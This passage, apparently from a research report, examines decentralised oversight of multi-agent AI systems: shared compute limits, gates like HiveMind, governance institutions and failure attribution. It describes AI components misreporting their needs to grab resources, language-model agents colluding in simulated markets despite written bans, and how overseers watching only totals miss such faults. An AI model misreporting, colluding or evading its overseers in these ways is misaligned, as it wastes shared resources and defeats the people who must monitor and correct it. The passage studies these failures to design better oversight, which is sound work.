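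Dividing the work doesn't solve the problem of pairs either. If ten owners have ten components each and check only the pairs among their own, they cover 450 of the 4,950 pairs. Overseers can also miss the same breaches. Suppose three overseers each miss 10% of breaches. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1% of breaches. If they are copies of one model reading the same summary, all three could miss close to 10%.

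The claim about the shared signal works well in the compute example. At a price of 4, component 1's overseer only has to check that component 1 doesn't buy compute worth less than 4 per unit, and doesn't need to know what components 2 and 3 are doing. However, the price covers only compute. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, mentions cases in which several agents each disclose something harmless that becomes sensitive in combination. One agent might reveal a patient's age and town, and another the date of the patient's hospital admission. The price of compute wouldn't change, and neither agent's overseer would see anything wrong.

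### What totals hide

When component 1 reported an a of 16 instead of 10 to get free compute, total value fell from 76 to 64. Total use stayed at 12, so an overseer who watches only total use sees a busy resource within its limit and misses the fall in value.

Separate figures for each component don't show whether component 1's report was honest. The components received 10, 2 and 0 units, which would be the best division if component 1's a really were 16. Component 1's overseer sees that it uses everything it receives. The overseers of components 2 and 3 see a shortage, which is normal when compute is scarce.

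To find the fault, someone has to move some compute and measure the results. Suppose the coordinator takes four units from component 1 and gives two to each of the other two components, which together gain 20 in value. If component 1's a is 10, it loses only 8, so the old division was wasteful. If its a is 16, it loses 32, and the coordinator should move the units back. No local overseer can run this trial alone, because it needs results from all three components. It also needs measurements of their output, because component 1 could falsely report a loss of 32.

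### Telling similar faults apart

The same records often fit both an innocent explanation and a worrying one. The table lists five common observations, each with a likely cause, the main alternative and a test that should tell them apart.

| Observation | Likely cause | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price keeps rising and falling | The coordinator overreacts or uses old figures | Needs really do rise and fall | Hold the price fixed and see whether requests settle |
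| Many requests arrive together | Components react alike to the same report | The work itself arrives in bursts | Publish the report at another time and see whether the burst moves |
| Forecasts are far below metered use | The component misjudges its work | Low forecasts win it jobs | Remove the reward for low forecasts and see whether they rise |
| Use is normal but output is poor | Components that exaggerate get too much compute | The jobs are hard or the model is weak | Move some compute and measure the change in output |
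| Two components' bids move together | They are colluding | Their workloads rise and fall together | Replace one with an unrelated program that has the same work |

The tests can be inconclusive, because both explanations can be true at once. A component may misjudge its work and also gain from low forecasts, in which case removing the reward would correct only part of the error. Replacing a bidder can also mislead. In an auction where each bidder's best bid depends on its rivals, an honest component would change its bids when it faced a new rival, so the overseer would need to work out how much an independent bidder's bids should change.

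All five tests require the power to change something, so an overseer who can only read logs can't run them. Some also carry risks. For example, holding the price fixed while needs rise could overload the resource, so the coordinator needs another way to keep use within the limit.

### When a price should give way to a limit

A price doesn't set a firm limit, because a component can use more by paying more. If an important job raises component 1's a to 16 while the price is 4, the component requests 12 units instead of 6, and total requests rise to 18. Component 1 pays the full 48 and breaks no rule, but a server that can handle only 12 units will still crash. Fines have the same weakness. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that aggressive agents may accept an occasional suspension as part of doing business.

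If a limit must never be broken, a program outside the component therefore has to enforce it, and that program must be able to refuse the component's requests. Weitzman similarly argued for quotas when harm rises steeply. The coordinator can still use a price to divide what is available below the limit.

The program may also have to start refusing requests early, because its information is always slightly out of date. Suppose each of the three components can use one more unit before the program registers it. To guarantee that use never exceeds 12, the program has to stop approving requests at nine, holding back three units as a *reserve margin*. If the components can count on only nine units, the best total value falls from 76 to 62.5, a loss of 13.5 per round. The program needs no margin if it approves each unit before a component uses it, so faster metering can add a good deal of value.

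### A gate in front of the model

In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a program that enforces limits of this kind on language-model agents. They built it after running 11 coding agents at once through a single Anthropic account. Three crashed when their connections failed, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The researchers believe that all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart, because the service had enough total capacity.

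HiveMind sits between the agents and the model provider, and the agents' own code doesn't have to change. It combines several controls:

- *Admission control* caps the number of requests in progress, and any further requests wait. The cap rises slowly while responses are prompt. It halves when responses slow down or fail, much as Internet senders slow down when they detect congestion.
- A *rate limit* caps the requests and tokens that agents may use in any one minute. HiveMind also pauses the agents when the provider's remaining allowance falls below a reserve, by default 10%.
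- A *circuit breaker* blocks all requests if at least half of the last 20 failed. After ten seconds it lets one request through as a test, and normal service resumes if that request succeeds.
- A token ceiling applies to each agent. HiveMind warns the agent at 85% of its ceiling. At 100% it saves the agent's work and stops it.
- Automatic retries deal with temporary errors. HiveMind waits longer after each failure and adds a random delay, and the agent notices only a slow response.

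In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72% to 100% of the agents failed without HiveMind, compared with 0% to 18% with it. With five agents, none failed either way. The researchers then removed one control at a time in a test with 11 agents. Without retries, 63.6% of the agents failed. With admission control alone, 81.8% failed, although the researchers had expected it to be enough.

The design of the test partly explains why retries mattered so much. The simulated server failed 13% of requests at random, and an agent died at the first error it couldn't recover from. An agent that made ten calls without retries would have had about a 25% chance of avoiding every random error. The test was small. With all its controls on, HiveMind lost 18% of the agents in one run of this scenario and none in another, so a difference of one or two agents means little.

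Agyemang and colleagues also tried HiveMind with real models running on local servers. It added less than three milliseconds to each request. No agent failed with or without it, because the local servers queued excess requests, so its benefit on a busy commercial service still needs testing.

A gate like this doesn't have to analyse what the agents are doing, so one gate can serve components with different owners. For the same reason, it would let component 1 take 10 of the 12 units. It works only if components can't reach the resource any other way, so they shouldn't hold their own keys to the provider's service. Because the circuit breaker counts all agents' requests together, one faulty agent that sends many failing requests could cut off all the others.

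### Who sets the rules and enforces them

A gate can hold total use below a limit, but somebody still has to choose the limit, check reports and deal with conduct that a gate can't block. One option is a single coordinator with the power to audit. Rauba and colleagues recommend treating this as what economists call a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party delegates work to another that knows more about it. They separate hidden information, which a component has before it takes a job, from hidden action, which is what it does afterwards. A coordinator can address hidden information by testing components before choosing one, and hidden action by monitoring them or paying by results.

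Paying by results can be expensive, as an example from Rauba and colleagues shows once its arithmetic is corrected. An employer can't see whether a miner works hard. The mine yields $2,000 if the miner finds gold and $500 otherwise, and hard work raises the chance of finding gold from one third to two thirds. The researchers conclude that a $100 bonus for finding gold would make the miner work hard and raise the employer's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

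In their model, however, the miner values a payment at the square root of its dollar amount, and hard work is a burden of 10 on the same scale. A $100 bonus is therefore worth 10, but working hard raises the chance of getting it by only about 33 percentage points, for an average gain of about 3.3. The bonus would have to be $900 to make hard work worthwhile, and the employer's expected profit would then be only $900. The employer earns more by paying no bonus and accepting less effort. A coordinator should likewise compare the cost of preventing bad work with the loss it causes.

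Another option, close to the one Hyland and colleagues favour, is to have local overseers report to a coordinator with limited powers. They would give each component hard bounds, such as a fixed compute budget, or soft ones, such as a charge for use. The coordinator would have a narrow mandate, other coordinators would cross-check its decisions, and people would take over the decisions that matter most for safety. They recognise that a coordinator with access to everything would bring back the single powerful system they want to avoid, and that limited components can still behave unpredictably as a group. Reporting upwards also lets overseers misreport, so component 1's overseer can exaggerate its needs just as component 1 can.

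A third option is a set of public rules that a shared institution enforces on everyone. Pierucci and colleagues call their version a governance graph. It lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the evidence that moves an agent from one state to another. One program searches public records for that evidence, and another applies the listed penalty and records it in a log that nobody can edit. Agents can return to good standing by following the rules for long enough.

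Of the three proposals, only this one has been tested directly. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues put two language-model agents in a simulated market, where each chose how much of several products to supply. The agents could collude by dividing the products between them, so each faced less competition. The researchers ran 90 markets without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt and 90 with the institution. Fines started at 35% of an agent's profit for the round and could reach 100%.

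Severe collusion occurred in 50% of markets without rules, 44.4% with the written ban and 5.6% with the institution. The institution reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The written ban was unreliable, and average collusion between two copies of GPT-5 Mini was higher with the ban than without it. A written instruction without enforcement is evidently a weak way to protect a shared limit.

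The main problem with the result is that the researchers measured collusion by high market concentration and unusual specialisation, which were also two of the four patterns that the institution looked for. The agents could have avoided those two and still restricted supply in some other way. Their total profit fell by 16%, but that figure includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much competition improved. Violations also continued, and the institution issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 markets. Continued violations may be acceptable when each one does limited harm, but this kind of oversight wouldn't protect a server that a single breach can crash.

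*Governing AI Economic Agency*, by Donnat, proposes controlling agents' access to resources instead of punishing them afterwards. An agent would have to prove certain properties, such as how freely it can act without approval, before it could use compute, energy or financial services. Older software for open agent systems, known as electronic institutions, already enforces entry conditions without inspecting the agents' internals, but Donnat's wider scheme is untested. She also warns against setting each condition separately. An agent that can both earn money and buy compute poses more risk than one that can do only one of these, partly because it can use its earnings to buy compute at almost any price.

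### Tracing a breach to one component

Suppose the three components use 6, 4 and 3 units, one more than the limit allows. If the coordinator assigned them shares of 6, 4 and 2, component 3 exceeded its share. Without assigned shares, any of the three could have prevented the breach by using one unit less, and the meter reading doesn't show which to blame. The coordinator therefore has to divide a joint limit in advance, or at least adopt a rule such as blaming whichever component made the last request.

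Even with assigned shares, component 3 may have used too much because component 2 sent it faulty data. Researchers use the term *failure attribution* for finding the agent and the step that caused a group of agents to fail at a task. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly calculated that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer.

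The BLADE method estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks up to two of those sources to see whether the agent used them correctly, introduced an error or passed on an old one. Finally, it uses the whole record to identify the decisive step.

In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much attributing a failure depends on what the investigator can see. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with complete records of what each agent received and produced. The table shows how often each approach identified the right agent and the right step. Chen and colleagues gave the investigating model the correct answer to the task, while Guo and colleagues did not.

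| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, average of five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, natural failures in hand-built systems | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, agents' outputs and little else | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full records and re-running the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The five-set average is inflated because three of the sets contain artificial failures. These come from Who&When Pro, whose makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The makers therefore know which error they inserted, although some runs still have more than one acceptable answer, according to *DeFA* (2026). The error in a natural failure is not known in advance, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*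 (2026) allows for more than one faulty step in a run. On natural failures in hand-built systems, BLADE found the right step no more often than a simple method that repeatedly halves the record to narrow the search.

Which agent is blamed can also depend on how blame is defined. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, misses it. Guo and colleagues blame the earliest error whose correction would have saved the task, which points to the first agent. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. An operator has to choose between these definitions before it penalises either agent, since each definition gives a different agent a reason to be careful.

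At these accuracy levels, attribution is useful for deciding where to look but is a poor basis for automatic penalties. An overseer who fined whichever agent the method named would fine the wrong one in three or four cases out of ten. None of these tests involved a breach of a shared limit, where a meter or gate can at least record what each agent used. The Cooperative AI Foundation still wants to fund tools for tracing failures to particular agents.

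Missing records are a particular problem for decentralised oversight because each owner may hold only part of the evidence. In Chen and colleagues' tests, losing the agents' inputs and the system description cut the share of correctly identified steps by almost half. An owner whose component caused a breach also has a reason to withhold its records. Owners that share a resource could agree beforehand to keep complete records and give them to an independent investigator after a breach. Everyday oversight could then stay local.
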